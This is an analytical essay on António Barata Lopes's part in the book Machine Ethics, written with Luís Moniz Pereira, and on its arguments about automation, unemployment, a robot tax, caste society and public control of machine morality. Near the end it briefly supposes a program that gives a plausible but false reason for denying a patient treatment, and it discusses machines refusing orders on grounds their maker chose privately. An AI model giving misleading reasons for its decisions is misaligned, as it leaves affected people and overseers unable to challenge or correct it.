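# António Barata Lopes on AI's social, economic and political consequences

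## The book and Lopes's part in it

António Barata Lopes is a Portuguese philosophy teacher and novelist. He and the computer scientist Luís Moniz Pereira wrote *Machine Ethics*, a book about how machines that make decisions might follow moral rules, and which rules those should be. Springer published it in English in January 2020, and NOVA.FCT Editorial published the Portuguese original, *Máquinas Éticas*, the same year. Much of the book, though, is about jobs, the distribution of wealth, political power and the regulation of AI. Lopes has no known publication, lecture or interview of his own on AI, so this joint work is the only known source for his views on the subject, and it takes some care to tell how much of it is his.

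António Barata Lopes teaches philosophy at Anselmo de Andrade, a state secondary school in Almada, near Lisbon, where he also coordinates the department of social and human sciences. He has a first degree in philosophy from the Portuguese Catholic University and a master's in philosophy from the Nova University of Lisbon. Parsifal published both of his novels, *O Vale da Tentação* (The Valley of Temptation) and *Como se Fosse a Última Vez*, which means "as if it were the last time". He also co-wrote a book about famous animals in history.

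Pereira, the academic of the pair, is an emeritus professor of computer science at Nova and became the founding president of the Portuguese Association for Artificial Intelligence in 1984. His work includes logic programming, in which a program consists of logical rules, and mathematical models of how cooperation evolves.

### How the two men made the book

Lopes had already helped Pereira with *A Máquina Iluminada* (The Enlightened Machine, 2016), in which Pereira argued that thinking is a kind of computation and does not need a biological body. By then Pereira had written dozens of papers on morality and machines, most of them in English and scattered across journals, conference talks and interviews. The two men wanted to turn this material into one book that Portuguese readers without technical training could follow. Pereira gave Lopes his whole digital collection and let him choose and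 arrange material from it freely. The book's structure then changed over about three years as they discussed it.

Pereira (2019) printed an early plan for the book in *On Morals for Machines and The Machinery of Morals*, the booklet of a lecture he gave in the town of Loulé that February. The plan was for about 250 pages, with sixty on how intelligence evolved, seventy on economic and social effects, and 120 on the morality of machines. The finished book has twenty short chapters and adds a last part about the future and who will control the machines, which Pereira and Lopes call "not very optimistic".

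Lopes and Pereira wrote the book as a dialogue between a scientist and a philosopher, and name Plato as the model. The speakers are unnamed. Commentary leads up to each question, and a dash opens the reply. The questioner often argues at length before asking anything. In chapter 3 he discusses viruses, which can crystallise to survive a hostile environment, then animal communication and the philosopher John Searle's doubts about thinking machines, before asking what people mean by artificial intelligence and whether it could ever become autonomous. The authors' own account rules out reading everything before the dash as Lopes and everything after it as Pereira.

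### Who wrote what

In the preface, Pereira and Lopes say that Lopes was to ask the questions and supply the history behind them, while Pereira's papers and lectures were to provide the answers. These roles mixed as the work went on. They credit Pereira with the technical content and the whole conception of AI, and take joint responsibility for the questions, the philosophical and social reflections, and the speculation about the future. By that account, both men share responsibility for all the book's arguments about work, wealth and power.

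In chapter 1, however, they describe the "social frameworks", as well as the research and the philosophy, as "led by Luís Moniz Pereira". Both accounts could be true, since Pereira could have led work that both men are responsible for. Still, someone who read only chapter 1 would credit Lopes with much less of the social argument than someone who read only the preface.

Pereira's solo statements from those years favour the version in chapter 1. In November 2018 he gave an interview to the Portuguese weekly *Visão*, which the journal *AI & Society* published in English a few months later as *A machine is cheaper than a human for the same task* (Pereira, 2018). He predicted that AI would take jobs, widen the gap between rich and poor and produce a society of castes. The owners of robots and software would be at the top, followed by the administrators of the machines and their executives, with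 the exploited at the bottom. He called for far more redistribution, and said that hundreds of thousands of people were earning money by teaching machines that would put them out of work. He did not mention a new social contract, a tax on robots or a national ethics commission for AI, all of which were in the Loulé lecture three months later. The lecture's list of castes was also slightly different, with the people who train the machines in place of the executives.

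Much of chapter 1 follows that lecture almost sentence by sentence. Both have the same account of the castes, with the fairy-tale opening "Once upon a time", the same comparison between machines and the slaves of ancient Greece, the same warning of an upheaval like the French Revolution, and the same complaint about American judges who consult statistical programs before they grant parole. In the lecture, Pereira introduced several of these as things he likes to say or usually says, which suggests that he had said them before. He and Lopes list both the lecture and the interview among the publications from which the book started.

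None of this settles who first thought of the arguments. The interview and the lecture both fall within the three years of collaboration, and Pereira may have been presenting ideas he had already discussed with Lopes in private. An older interview, *As máquinas estão cada vez mais humanas* (Expresso, 2016), helps a little. In it, Pereira already described ethics as a set of rules that make collective life possible, and he wanted such rules in machines. He said nothing about jobs or wealth, and described a future in which people and machines grow together and help each other. So the moral theory is older than the work on *Machine Ethics*, whereas the earliest known versions of the social arguments date from 2018 and 2019. Lopes was also involved in the 2016 book, but by then Pereira had been publishing on the evolution of cooperation with other co-authors for several years.

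Chapter 1 also has passages with no counterpart in the lecture, and it is easier to suspect that Lopes wrote these. The chapter opens with several pages of Greek myth: Hephaestus and his golden servants; Pandora as an artificial woman whom Zeus sent to punish humankind; and Prometheus, who thought before he acted, and his brother Epimetheus, who did not. Under the original plan, Lopes was responsible for the historical background. Helena Barbas, who revised the Portuguese manuscript, credits him in her foreword with the "philosophical metaphors" that made Pereira's work more accessible. Lopes's authorship of these passages is only a guess, since neither man signed any of the arguments separately. The end of the chapter reuses the text of the book proposal with a small addition. In the proposal, the effect of AI on work calls for an updated social morality, meaning the moral rules by which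 a society shares work, wealth and power. In the book it also calls for "a renewed social contract", which is close to the phrase Pereira had used at Loulé.

Since the book was published, Pereira has continued to present its material alone. His undated article *Da maquinaria da moral à moral da máquina*, which cites the book, repeats long stretches of chapter 1 under his name only and changes some of the claims about research back to the first person singular. In *From Machine Morals to the Machinery of Morality* (2021), he presented the book's non-technical themes to a Lions Club in Guimarães. The invitation to the book's launch at Nova in October 2021, Pereira's *Convite para a apresentação do livro “Máquinas Éticas”* (2021), names both Pereira and Lopes, but Lopes has no similar series of articles and talks.

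Pereira probably supplied most of the social arguments, and Lopes probably selected, ordered and questioned them and helped to phrase them. Lopes also put his name to them and accepted responsibility for them in the preface. That makes him an author of the arguments even if they began with Pereira, so it makes sense to attribute them to both men.

### Two moral problems

Pereira and Lopes start from the fact that machines now do cognitive work that until recently only people could do. They think this raises two moral problems. One is what kind of society people want to build with automation and the new power to process data. The other is how to program decision-making machines to act on principles acceptable to the humans who live and work alongside them.

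The authors treat the first of these, unemployment and inequality, as a moral problem, though it is usually left to economists. They take morality to include producing good as well as avoiding harm, "the greatest good for the greatest number of people", which plainly makes mass unemployment a moral matter. João Caraça, who wrote the second foreword, finds a similar thought in a note that Bento de Jesus Caraça published in 1939 on what people then called the problem of machinism. The elder Caraça saw the evil in the unequal distribution of what machines produce, not in the machines, which made it a question of social morality.

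The problem of programming arises because machines act with less and less supervision. Pereira and Lopes want a machine to be able to refuse an order that would harm people. A machine that could only obey would be in the position of the Nazi defendants at Nuremberg, who pleaded that they had followed orders. But nobody understands human morality precisely enough to write it as a program. In the 2016 interview with Expresso, Pereira said that adults act ethically without quite knowing how their ethics works, just as children speak before they know any grammar. Ethical theories also conflict, and Pereira and Lopes think most people live by a changing mixture of them. Writing in 2019, they did not expect a machine with general moral competence any time soon. They proposed starting where people have already written down the norms, in hospitals, in prisons and in the rules of war, and gradually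 adding exceptions and new norms.

The two problems are hard to separate. In chapter 2 the authors imagine a robot that diagnoses patients and chooses their treatment, in a hospital where some therapies cost six-figure sums and the money cannot cover everyone. They ask whether the robot should give such a therapy to an elderly patient, and whether, if it can save only one of two people, it should choose a middle-aged doctor who may go on to help many others or a young person with more years to live. They present this as a question about what criteria to give the machine, but a programmer cannot supply the criteria until somebody has dealt with the other problem and decided how a society should share scarce care.

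### Morality as a set of mechanisms

The "machinery of morality" in the book's subtitle refers to its view of where moral rules come from. Pereira and Lopes hold that morality evolved because it allows groups to cooperate. Someone alone on an island doesn't need it. In a group, everybody gains if all contribute, but each member is tempted to benefit without contributing, and moral rules restrain that temptation. Pereira and Lopes therefore see the rules as mechanisms that people could build into machines if they understood them well enough.

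Pereira's work on guilt is the main example in chapter 1. It uses evolutionary game theory, in which simulated players meet repeatedly and tend to copy the strategies that score highest. They play the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where a player does better in any single round by cheating, whatever the other does, but two players who both cooperate do better than two who both cheat. In the version Pereira describes in the Loulé booklet, a player capable of guilt counts its own transgressions. Once the count reaches a threshold, the player punishes itself, which lowers its score, and switches to cooperation. Players who do this regardless of their partner's attitude lose out to players without guilt, and cooperation never becomes established. Cooperation can thrive if guilty players make amends only when a partner who has cheated also shows guilt.

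The simulation is decent evidence that a certain kind of guilt can sustain cooperation, given that game's rewards. Pereira and Lopes go further and conclude that humans feel guilt because evolution selected for it. A simulation can make that explanation plausible, but it can't show that guilt evolved in humans for that reason.

Cooperation also doesn't guarantee fairness, which matters more for the social half of the book. A set of rules can hold a society together and still treat many of its members badly. The authors' own example is ancient Greece, and they stress that its achievements depended on a mass of slaves without rights. When they ask for the wealth that machines create to benefit everyone equally, they appeal to a value that the theory of cooperation doesn't obviously provide. They could reply that a very unequal society will end in revolt, as they predict, and that rules that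 end in revolt have failed as mechanisms for cooperation too. But the case against inequality then depends on that forecast, and slavery in the ancient world lasted for centuries.

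## Work, wealth and the new social contract

Pereira and Lopes also have an argument for sharing the wealth that does not depend on a revolt. They never set it out in one place, but chapters 1, 5, 8 and 10 of *Machine Ethics* contain all the steps:

1. Most people spend their working lives on routine tasks.
2. Machines will do these tasks more cheaply than people can.
3. New kinds of work will not make up for the lost jobs.
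4. As things stand, the gains go to the people who own the machines.
5. Society as a whole produced the knowledge behind the machines.
6. So society as a whole should share the gains, and this requires a new social contract, meaning a reformed settlement between capital and labour.

The claim about knowledge would apply just as well if machines made their owners rich without putting anyone out of work. The predictions about jobs make the problem urgent, and they explain why Pereira and Lopes want to tax machines in particular.

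### The job forecasts

In chapter 10 the authors discuss a promise they attribute to the heads of technology companies, that machines will do the routine work and so give doctors more time for patients and teachers more time for students. They reply that for most people the routine work is the job. Their examples are driving a truck, working on an assembly line, teaching standard material, analysing stock market data and interpreting medical images. This is already a broad notion of routine, and in chapter 1 they go beyond it, where the main threat is robots and software that can replace doctors, teachers and assistants in nursing homes. So the argument really depends on machines doing enough work more cheaply than people, not on most work being routine.

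The numbers in the book are less convincing. In chapter 1, Pereira and Lopes write that reports by McKinsey, the Pew Research Centre, the OECD and PricewaterhouseCoopers point to 15–20% additional unemployment in 2030 because of AI alone. They presumably mean percentage points, which would take a country from 6% unemployment to 21–26%. In chapter 10 they cite McKinsey for a different forecast, that between 75 and 375 million people, or 3–14% of the world's workforce, will have to change occupation by 2030 to keep a full-time job. They add that Pew, PricewaterhouseCoopers and the OECD have comparable numbers, so they credit the same four organisations with both forecasts. But someone who changes occupation and keeps a full-time job is not unemployed, and McKinsey's 2017 report even suggested that there might be enough work for full employment up to 2030 in most of its scenarios. In chapter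 1, Pereira and Lopes seem to have counted people who would have to change occupation as unemployed.

They also cite McKinsey's estimate that in 60% of occupations, at least 30% of activities could be automated. We can't infer much about unemployment from this either, because a job can lose a third of its tasks and still exist.

By the middle of 2026, nothing like the forecast in chapter 1 had happened in the United States. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records covering millions of American workers up to June 2026 and found no evidence of widespread job losses. In a report on the study, *Researchers find no notable AI-related rise in unemployment*, the payroll association GPA (2026) says that employment has grown by about 6% since late 2022, including in the occupations most exposed to AI.

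Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment among people aged 22–25 in occupations exposed to AI is 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with that of their peers in less exposed jobs. The gap has widened steadily since they first reported it in August 2025. Experienced workers have no comparable gap. In customer service, where Pereira and Lopes expected machines to replace people in call centres, older workers' employment has held steady or grown, according to a policy brief from SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford. The brief also cites research that found similar effects on young people's hiring in Britain.

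The 19% is a relative gap, so it does not mean that 19% of these young people are out of work. Some will have found jobs elsewhere. Factors other than AI, such as higher interest rates, may also have hit the firms that usually hire them. Still, the book would lead one to expect roughly this pattern, a widening gap in exactly the exposed jobs. Pereira and Lopes worried about skilled people who train machines and then lose their jobs to them, but so far the losers seem to be mostly people whom firms never hired.

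The authors are also less consistent about new jobs than their argument requires. In chapter 6 they say that computerisation adds to unemployment if nobody provides compensating jobs in information technology, which allows for the possibility that somebody will. In chapter 10 they say flatly that the new jobs will not compensate. They could defend this stronger claim with a point from chapter 1, that programs are reaching cognitive levels that only humans had until now. When earlier machines took over physical work, people could move into offices. If software can do office work as well, it is harder to say what work they could move into next. This is a serious reason to doubt that new jobs will make up for the lost ones as they did before, and software has improved enormously since 2019. But it doesn't support a figure of 15–20% or the date of 2030.

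### Merit and shared knowledge

Pereira and Lopes think it extremely unfair that the benefits of AI should go mainly to the shareholders and managers of the companies that sell it. In chapter 5 they list the people who made the technology possible: families who invested in their children, the schools and universities that taught them, and research centres which taxpayers often funded. In chapter 8 they use this to attack meritocracy, the idea that people with great wealth have earned it by talent and effort. They argue that to show any merit a person needs a family, schools, courts, parliaments and security forces, most of which other people pay for. They call meritocracy a fallacious concept and conclude that those with political and economic power have a duty to distribute wealth fairly.

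One can accept all of this about schools and courts and still think merit exists. Two engineers may have had the same education and public grants, yet only one builds something useful, and their shared background cannot explain the difference. But the successful engineer did not produce the whole result alone, so merit cannot justify keeping all of it.

A more awkward objection is that society has already been paid. Teachers earned salaries, universities received grants, and taxpayers got educated doctors and engineers in return for their taxes. The company pays taxes too. A baker who sells bread to an inventor has no claim on the invention, and it isn't obvious why a school should be different.

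Part of the reply is that some contributors were paid for something else. Chapter 1 describes doctors who teach machines to read X-rays and interpret tests. A hospital pays a radiologist to diagnose patients. If a company then uses her diagnoses to build her replacement, her salary may never have covered that use. But this reply applies only to some contributors, and a company could meet it by paying them properly.

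The better reply is that an owner's share of an invention's value depends on patent law, company law and taxation, and a society can choose these rules. The owner cannot claim that he had a right to his present share before the rules existed. If that is right, a society may change the rules when they start to produce bad results, whether or not it owes the baker anything. Pereira and Lopes come close to this argument when they say that individual merit could not appear without an organised society.

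Even the better reply shows only that a society may redistribute the gains, not how far it should go. The authors want everyone to benefit equally, but the history of who contributed what doesn't support that, since some people contributed far more than others. That history is also international. If researchers in many countries produced the knowledge, a contract between Portuguese workers and Portuguese firms would leave out most of the people with a claim, and probably most of the owners.

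Chapter 10 briefly makes another argument, which may be stronger. It compares a life to capital that somebody has to amortise, or recover the cost of over time. A worker who has spent years preparing for a job and has given her employer her best should not be discarded because an algorithm does the measurable parts of the job more efficiently. This argument gives a specific person a claim to specific help without requiring anyone to work out who invented what.

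### A machine that pays the worker's taxes

In the book's most definite proposal, Pereira and Lopes argue that a machine that takes a worker's job should also take over the worker's obligations. They point out in chapter 1 that workers' contributions support today's pensioners and their taxes help pay for the national health service and the government. In practice, the machine's owner would pay. In chapter 10 they extend the rule to software, which they consider a greater danger than robots because it spreads so easily.

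In Portugal, for example, the standard contribution rates have for years been 23.75% of gross pay from the employer and 11% from the employee. If a clerk earns €20,000 a year and we assume for simplicity that she pays 10% of it in income tax, the state receives €8,950: €4,750 in employer contributions, €2,200 in her own contributions and €2,000 in income tax. She costs the firm €24,750 and takes home €15,800.

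Suppose a machine can do her job for €17,000 a year. Without a robot tax, the firm saves €7,750 by replacing her. Under the rule, it would owe the state another €8,950, raising the machine's total cost to €25,950, so it would be cheaper to keep the clerk. The firm would replace her only if the machine cost less than €15,800 before the tax, which is her take-home pay.

The rule is attractive partly because it would remove the tax advantage that machines have over workers. At present the firm compares the price of a machine with the price of a person plus the taxes on that person, so it may choose the machine even when it costs more than the person before tax. The rule would overcorrect a little, because the firm's saving becomes profit, which the state already taxes. And if the clerk soon finds another job, the state will collect contributions from both her and the machine.

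Pensions complicate it further. The clerk's contributions pay for other people's pensions now and earn her one later, but a machine never retires. The proposal does not specify whether the machine's payments should continue to build up the pension of the person it replaced, which would matter a great deal to somebody who lost her job at fifty.

The rule works best when one machine replaces one person. For partial replacement, the book proposes that people work less for the same salary. Suppose a program does a fifth of the work of each of five accountants. If all five move to a four-day week on full pay, the state loses nothing and the accountants gain a free day, but the firm has paid for a program and saved no money. If the firm uses the same program to dismiss one accountant instead, it has replaced a whole person and owes the tax. A workable settlement would probably have to split the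 gain between the firm and the accountants, but the book has no formula for that.

Software is harder to count. A firm might run one copy of a program that does the work of fifty clerks, or fifty copies that each do the work of one, so a tax per copy would make no sense. The tax office would have to count lost jobs instead, which means deciding which dismissals were due to the software and how long to tax the firm for each one.

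The rule works worst for a new firm that never employed anyone. Suppose the firm opens with software instead of clerks and undercuts an older competitor, which loses its customers and lets its clerks go. The new firm owes nothing because it replaced nobody on its own payroll. If the older firm had bought the same software to survive, it would have owed the full tax. The rule also doesn't cover the young people in the American payroll data, if AI is the reason firms did not hire them, because they never had contributions for a machine to take over.

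A tax on profits, or on income from capital generally, would avoid these problems. It would apply to the new firm as well as the old one, and nobody would have to define a robot. It also fits the paper's moral argument better, since the new firm relies on publicly funded knowledge just as much as its competitor does. But it would give up the simple idea of a machine replacing a worker, and the equal treatment of person and machine in the clerk's case.

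The main argument against a robot tax is that it discourages firms from using the cheapest method of production, which leaves less wealth to share. The argument for it is that slower automation protects the wages of people who compete with the machines. In *Should Robots Be Taxed?*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2022) weighed these effects in a mathematical model of the US economy in which automation gets cheaper and people choose what skills to acquire. They found that cheaper automation could cause a massive rise in income inequality under the current US tax system. The best policy in the model is to tax robots only until today's routine workers retire, because those workers can no longer move into other kinds of work.

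In another summary of the work, Rebelo and colleagues say that combining a robot tax with a more progressive income tax would reduce inequality but make the economy substantially less efficient. They say an income tax designed from scratch to balance equality against the incentive to work could reduce inequality with less loss of efficiency. If the government instead keeps the existing tax system and adds an equal payment to everyone, a robot tax is worth having as long as automation is partial.

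These results support Pereira and Lopes's case for a tax, but only for a generation or so. They fit the idea that others should not simply write off a worker's investment in training, because the tax is there to help people who trained before the machines came. In the model, the tax helps by slowing the replacement of workers, whereas Pereira and Lopes mainly want it to keep pensions and public services funded, and would be glad to see machines do the drudgery.

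The zero tax, however, depends on younger people being able to choose work that robots do not do. If AI becomes good at that work too, as Pereira and Lopes expect, a new generation will not be able to avoid competing with it by choosing different skills, and the model's reason for ending the tax will be much weaker. So the disagreement about the tax depends largely on the disagreement about new jobs.

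The new social contract has little definite content apart from the tax and the shorter hours. The authors want the relation between labour and capital "reformulated and updated", and in chapter 20 they want people to talk less about growth and competition. They do not say how much of the gains should go to workers, whether the public should own some of the machines, or what people without work should live on. The proposal is a useful list of what a settlement would have to deal with, but it is not yet specific enough for anyone to accept or reject.

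### Slaves, castes and revolt

Pereira and Lopes hope that people can live like the free citizens of ancient Athens, but without human slaves. In chapter 1 they say that machines already serve as slaves, and that this raises no ethical problem for the time being. Everyone could become freer if everyone shared in what the machines produce. In chapter 20 they argue that the agricultural machines of the Industrial Revolution took over the role of slaves at about the time abolition movements succeeded. They say that AI could complete the process, and that people have a duty to end slavery if they have the power to do so.

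The history is more mixed than this suggests. The cotton gin, a 1790s machine that separated the fibre from the seeds, made slavery in the American South more profitable and helped it spread. A machine that saves labour at one stage of production can increase the demand for forced labour at another. This supports the paper's main point that the effect of a machine depends on who owns it and under what rules.

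They also stretch the word "slave" very far, applying it to people in legal bondage, to employees whose wages only just pay for food, housing and transport, and to managers who work twelve hours a day and drive expensive cars. They call these managers "foremen", who help to enslave others without realising that they are slaves themselves. If a rich manager is a slave, the word no longer identifies what was so terrible about slavery.

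The paper's treatment of machines makes this worse. The paper allows that machines may one day become conscious, and suggests that people could program them to enjoy their servitude. Yet it does not accept contentment as an excuse for enslaving humans. It compares people who fail to see their own enslavement to the prisoners in Plato's cave, who take shadows for reality, and says such people need liberating. The paper does consider emancipating conscious machines, but it doesn't explain why contentment would make slavery acceptable for them and not for humans.

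They expect a caste society if the owners keep the gains. Chapter 1 gives the ranks from Pereira's lecture, and chapter 10 gives those from his interview, which have executives in place of the people who train the machines. The trainers are the more interesting group, because they join the people at the bottom once they have taught the machines enough. Chapter 10 also describes life lower down, where an architect who belongs to an online platform receives an email, spends a couple of hours checking that a design produced by software complies with the regulations, and signs it.

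"Caste" implies that people cannot leave the rank they were born into, and the authors do not explain what would hold them there. Anyone can buy shares in a company that makes robots, but most people have to save from their wages to do so, and they could not if machines pushed wages down far enough. Those who already own machines could then pass them on to their children, while nobody else could afford to buy any. Something like a caste might develop without any law to enforce it. But this would require a general fall in wages, which is a much bigger change than a decline in entry-level jobs.

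Pereira and Lopes predict that such a society will explode. In chapter 1 they expect something much wider and deeper than the yellow vest protests that began in France in 2018. In chapter 10 they say that inequality will reach a threshold of resentment beyond which the social contract breaks down, but they do not say where that threshold lies.

Some of their other forecasts count against this one. In chapter 10 they warn that AI is giving states a worrying capacity for surveillance and control, and in chapter 8 that robust technological dictatorships could emerge. In chapter 20 many of the enslaved do not know that they are enslaved and may resist being freed. All of this would make a revolt less likely, or easier to put down. The caste society might then be stable, which would be worse than the explosion in some ways because nothing would force the owners to give it up. Workers have usually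 won concessions because they could withhold labour that somebody needed. If machines can do the work, a strike loses most of its force, so the time to negotiate a new social contract is while employers still need people.

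## Why machine ethics is a question for citizens

Society needs a new social contract, and Pereira and Lopes want the public to help negotiate it and decide what machines may do. They do not want to leave this to engineers or the companies that employ them.

João Caraça's foreword finds a precedent in a 1939 note on machinism, which the mathematician Bento de Jesus Caraça added to the printed text of a lecture on the culture of the individual. He was impatient with people terrified of a world ruled by machines, since nobody could any longer imagine normal development without machines. He thought the real problem was distribution, which technicians could not solve. "It is up to men," he wrote. João Caraça applies this to the book itself. He calls writing it an act of citizenship and says that reading and debating it will be another.

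The authors make their own argument across several chapters. Machines endanger a society through the institutions that use them, so somebody has to watch those institutions. How they use machines depends on values, which a professional code for engineers cannot settle. Machines that live among people must share a morality with them, and whoever makes a decision, human or machine, must be able to justify it. A society therefore has to work out the morality of its machines together with its own, which requires an informed public.

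### Where the danger comes from

In chapter 6, Pereira and Lopes say that all artefacts and all knowledge, from the hammer to nuclear physics, are "equally dangerous". A danger spreads to a whole society only through institutions, which can also prevent it. Good laws help, but the public still has to monitor how they work.

Their examples are modest and rather old-fashioned. Someone buys a chess book, fills in the form that comes with it, and days later finds a chessboard salesman at the door. An office designs its forms to suit the programmer, and anyone who objects to the result has to fill in another form. Staff blame the computer, and nobody can ask it for an explanation. People trust a result because the program has no errors, even though the model behind it may be wrong. Better programming would not solve most of these problems, because they come from how an organisation uses the program.

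But a hammer and nuclear physics are not equally dangerous, and design can matter as much as use. According to chapter 9, nobody can control a swarm of drones by supervising each one, because the group's behaviour emerges from how the drones interact, and the idea of always keeping a human in control is utopian. An army still has to decide to buy the drones, but even a well-run army could lose control of them.

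In the same chapter they write that "Knowledge itself is never dangerous". This is hard to reconcile with their account of the atomic bomb in chapter 5, where they say that Einstein and the scientists who developed the bomb warned of the dangers, but that war and the demand for cheap energy made the warnings irrelevant. Governments dropped two bombs on cities, tested others with little regard for radiation, and built enough to destroy the planet several times over. Physics made this possible, even though it did none of it by itself, and nobody could make governments forget the physics. A society that knows its institutions are reckless therefore has a reason to be careful about what knowledge it gives them.

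The bomb also casts some doubt on the hope the authors place in an informed public. The scientists who warned about it were about as well informed as anyone could be, but their warnings made little difference. So the public would need some power as well as information, including access to what companies and governments are building and a way to stop it.

### What engineers cannot settle

Civil engineers have codes for making buildings withstand earthquakes or keep out noise. Pereira and Lopes argue in chapter 1 that no such code could be enough for machine ethics, because these machines affect human values and the organisation of society. For example, the driverless car in chapter 2 may have to either run over pedestrians or endanger its passengers in an emergency. An engineer can calculate the braking distance and estimate each person's chance of survival, but she can't determine from these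 figures whose safety should come first. Pereira and Lopes also ask whether the reader would buy a car that put pedestrians first. If most buyers would refuse, carmakers have a commercial reason to protect the passengers.

The contrast with buildings is weaker than they suggest. A building code also reflects a judgement about how much a society will pay to make a collapse less likely, and engineers do not usually make that judgement alone. This helps their case, because if public authorities help decide how strong a wall must be, they should also help decide whom a car protects.

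Still, a society could leave questions about values to judges, philosophers or a national ethics commission for AI, which the authors propose. The best reason to involve citizens is that they have to live with the consequences and disagree about which ones are acceptable. Experts can advise, but the final decision should rest with officials voters can remove.

Expertise can help a society a great deal, though. Chapter 17, on using AI to understand human morals, describes players who agree in advance to cooperate and who pay compensation if they break the agreement. Raising the compensation helps only up to a threshold, roughly the cost of the agreement plus the benefit of cooperation. If these are 1 and 4, compensation of 50 works no better than compensation of 5.

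Jeffrey White's *Pereira book review* (2020), a draft for the journal *Prometheus*, gives this as an example of how such models could help policymakers. White, a philosopher at the University of Twente, was a sympathetic reader. He had co-edited a 2015 volume on machine ethics that included two chapters Pereira co-wrote. Pereira announced the review to Portuguese AI researchers in a message headed *first review of our recent book “Machine Ethics”* (2020).

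A regulator might use the result to set a fine for companies that break promises about their software. If only half of the breaches were detected, the fine would have to be about twice as high to have the same effect. But the regulator can't use the model to decide what the companies should have to promise.

### One morality for people and machines

Pereira and Lopes would let robots on Mars have their own morals, since there are no humans there, but not robots that live among people. In chapters 2 and 10 they reject separate moralities for machines and humans, and say that morality applies to any agent that can give reasons for its decisions. In chapter 12 they expect people and machines to share a moral vocabulary, with words for right and wrong, selfishness, guilt and apology.

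People who share a morality need not all follow the same rules. The authors ask why we readily accept a human driver who saves himself, but might forbid a machine to put its passengers first. One answer is that the driver is frightened and has half a second to react, while the manufacturer decides calmly, months in advance, for every car it sells. We can therefore apply the same moral principles to both and excuse only the driver.

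Disagreement among humans is a harder problem. The authors accept that there is no universal ethical theory. Chapter 16 describes a benefactor at a charity dinner who poses for a photograph while signing a cheque for €100,000 to help disadvantaged children. A utilitarian, who judges actions by their consequences, approves because the money will keep the charity going for years. A follower of Kant, who looks at the motive, sees only self-promotion. The authors associate the first view with English-speaking countries and the second with continental Europe, and add an Eastern morality that puts the group first. This division is too neat, because people in the same country, and often in the same family, disagree in the same ways.

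Their solution, proposed in chapter 10, is to give machines general rules and then configure them with the precepts of each culture. In chapter 14 they look for elements common to all moral systems, such as cooperating, expressing intentions, admitting guilt and apologising. But people who all understand apology can disagree about when one is due, and a hospital robot couldn't use any of these elements to decide which patient to treat. It would need the local rules for that, and somebody would have to decide what the culture's precepts are and what to do about the people who reject them.

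The general layer isn't neutral either. Chapter 14 describes a study at Nova that simulated selfish agents, purely altruistic agents, and agents that balanced the two. After some moves, the balanced agents refused to cooperate with the pure altruists, because the altruists were feeding the free riders. The authors conclude that Jesus's demand that people turn the other cheek is unreasonable and ends up creating distrust. A Christian could accept the simulation and reply that Jesus was not trying to maximise cooperation. The conclusion depends on judging a morality by how well it serves the group, and that standard is part of the disagreement.

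Agreement on a procedure may be enough. People who disagree about euthanasia can still agree on who makes the law, what reasons officials must give and how a patient can appeal. If a similar procedure produced the rules for machines, people could accept rules they had voted against, as they do with many laws. But they could challenge a decision only if they knew the reasons for it.

### Giving reasons

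In chapter 10, Pereira and Lopes object to statistical programs that influence job applications, medical decisions and court judgments but cannot justify the results to the people affected. They reject the argument that an algorithm cannot be accountable because it is not a person, since we hold states and companies to account and these are not people with bodies either. We also don't let states and companies excuse themselves by saying they were just following orders. Pereira and Lopes extend this to programs, and want whoever carries out an order to be able to criticise it.

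The comparison is a better argument for holding companies accountable for their algorithms than for holding the algorithms themselves accountable. It shows that accountability doesn't require a body, but a court can fine a company, seize its records and imprison its directors, while an algorithm has no money or freedom to lose. Holding the algorithm accountable in place of its owner would mean accepting the excuse from chapter 6 that it was the computer's fault.

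The same is true of apologies. In chapter 16 the authors ask whether we might accept an apology from a machine, and whether it would forgive us if we did not forgive it. They want apologies to be sincere, whoever makes them. The players in Pereira's simulations lose something when they feel guilt, but a hospital robot that merely says sorry loses nothing. If the hospital compensates the patient and corrects the robot, the apology has a cost and changes something, but then the hospital is the one apologising.

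A soldier who disobeys an order follows his own conscience, but if machines could refuse orders, a million copies of a program would all refuse the same one, on grounds that their maker had chosen. If the maker chose those grounds privately, it would have a veto over what its customers, and perhaps even a government, could do. This seems to be the best argument for settling the morality of machines in public. We may well want machines that refuse to do harm, but a company should not be the only one to decide what counts as harm.

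The reasons given for a decision also have to be the real ones. According to chapter 9, we make 95% of our moral decisions by reflex, and people who agree on a decision often struggle to explain it. The figure is unsourced, but people certainly do find reasons after the event, and a language model can do the same very fluently. Suppose a program denies a patient an expensive treatment and states that he is unlikely to benefit, when his postcode was the deciding factor. The stated reason might be a good one, but he can't properly appeal without knowing what caused the decision.

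Chapter 14 uses counterfactual reasoning to judge intentions. This means working out what would have happened if one thing had been different. If someone could not have achieved his purpose without a harmful side effect, he may have intended the harm. An inspector could use similar reasoning to test the hospital's program, by running the same case again with a different postcode. If the decision changed, the program's explanation had left something out. A patient couldn't run this test at home, so his right to an explanation would be much more useful if an inspector had access to the program.

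### The public that has to keep watch

Pereira and Lopes ask the public to monitor institutions, but they also describe a public that could hardly do so. They draw on the Hungarian Marxist György Lukács, whose theory of reification holds that relations between people in a capitalist economy come to look like relations between things. On this account, people lose sight of society as a whole and become disoriented, and more information makes this worse if they cannot connect it. Experts understand their own field and passively accept everything else, and work leaves people too tired to do much with their free time. Pereira and Lopes conclude that the vast majority "do not live but fulfil pre-established algorithms".

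In chapter 14 they add evidence from psychology. Solomon Asch asked people to compare the lengths of lines after actors had given wrong answers, and Stanley Milgram told people to give a stranger what they believed were electric shocks. The authors take these experiments to show that conformity and obedience are very common, and say it would take a "highly unlikely social change" for everyone to become critical and informed. Asch's results are more encouraging, because his subjects gave the right answer most of the time and conformed much less when even one other person dissented.

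In chapter 6, Lopes and his co-author call for more computing education, starting in universities so that there are enough teachers, and ask computer scientists to stop treating their work as neutral. They prefer small, local changes to a grand plan. In chapter 2 they also call for better-organised NGOs. But in chapter 4 they say that nobody can decree critical thinking and that schooling generally works against it, especially in engineering. In chapter 8 they describe education as a system for reproducing memes, or units of culture that pass from one brain to another. If they are right, more of the same schooling will not produce the public they need. It is a little odd that a book co-written by a philosophy teacher puts computing first, since philosophy lessons are an obvious place to practise giving reasons and questioning other people's.

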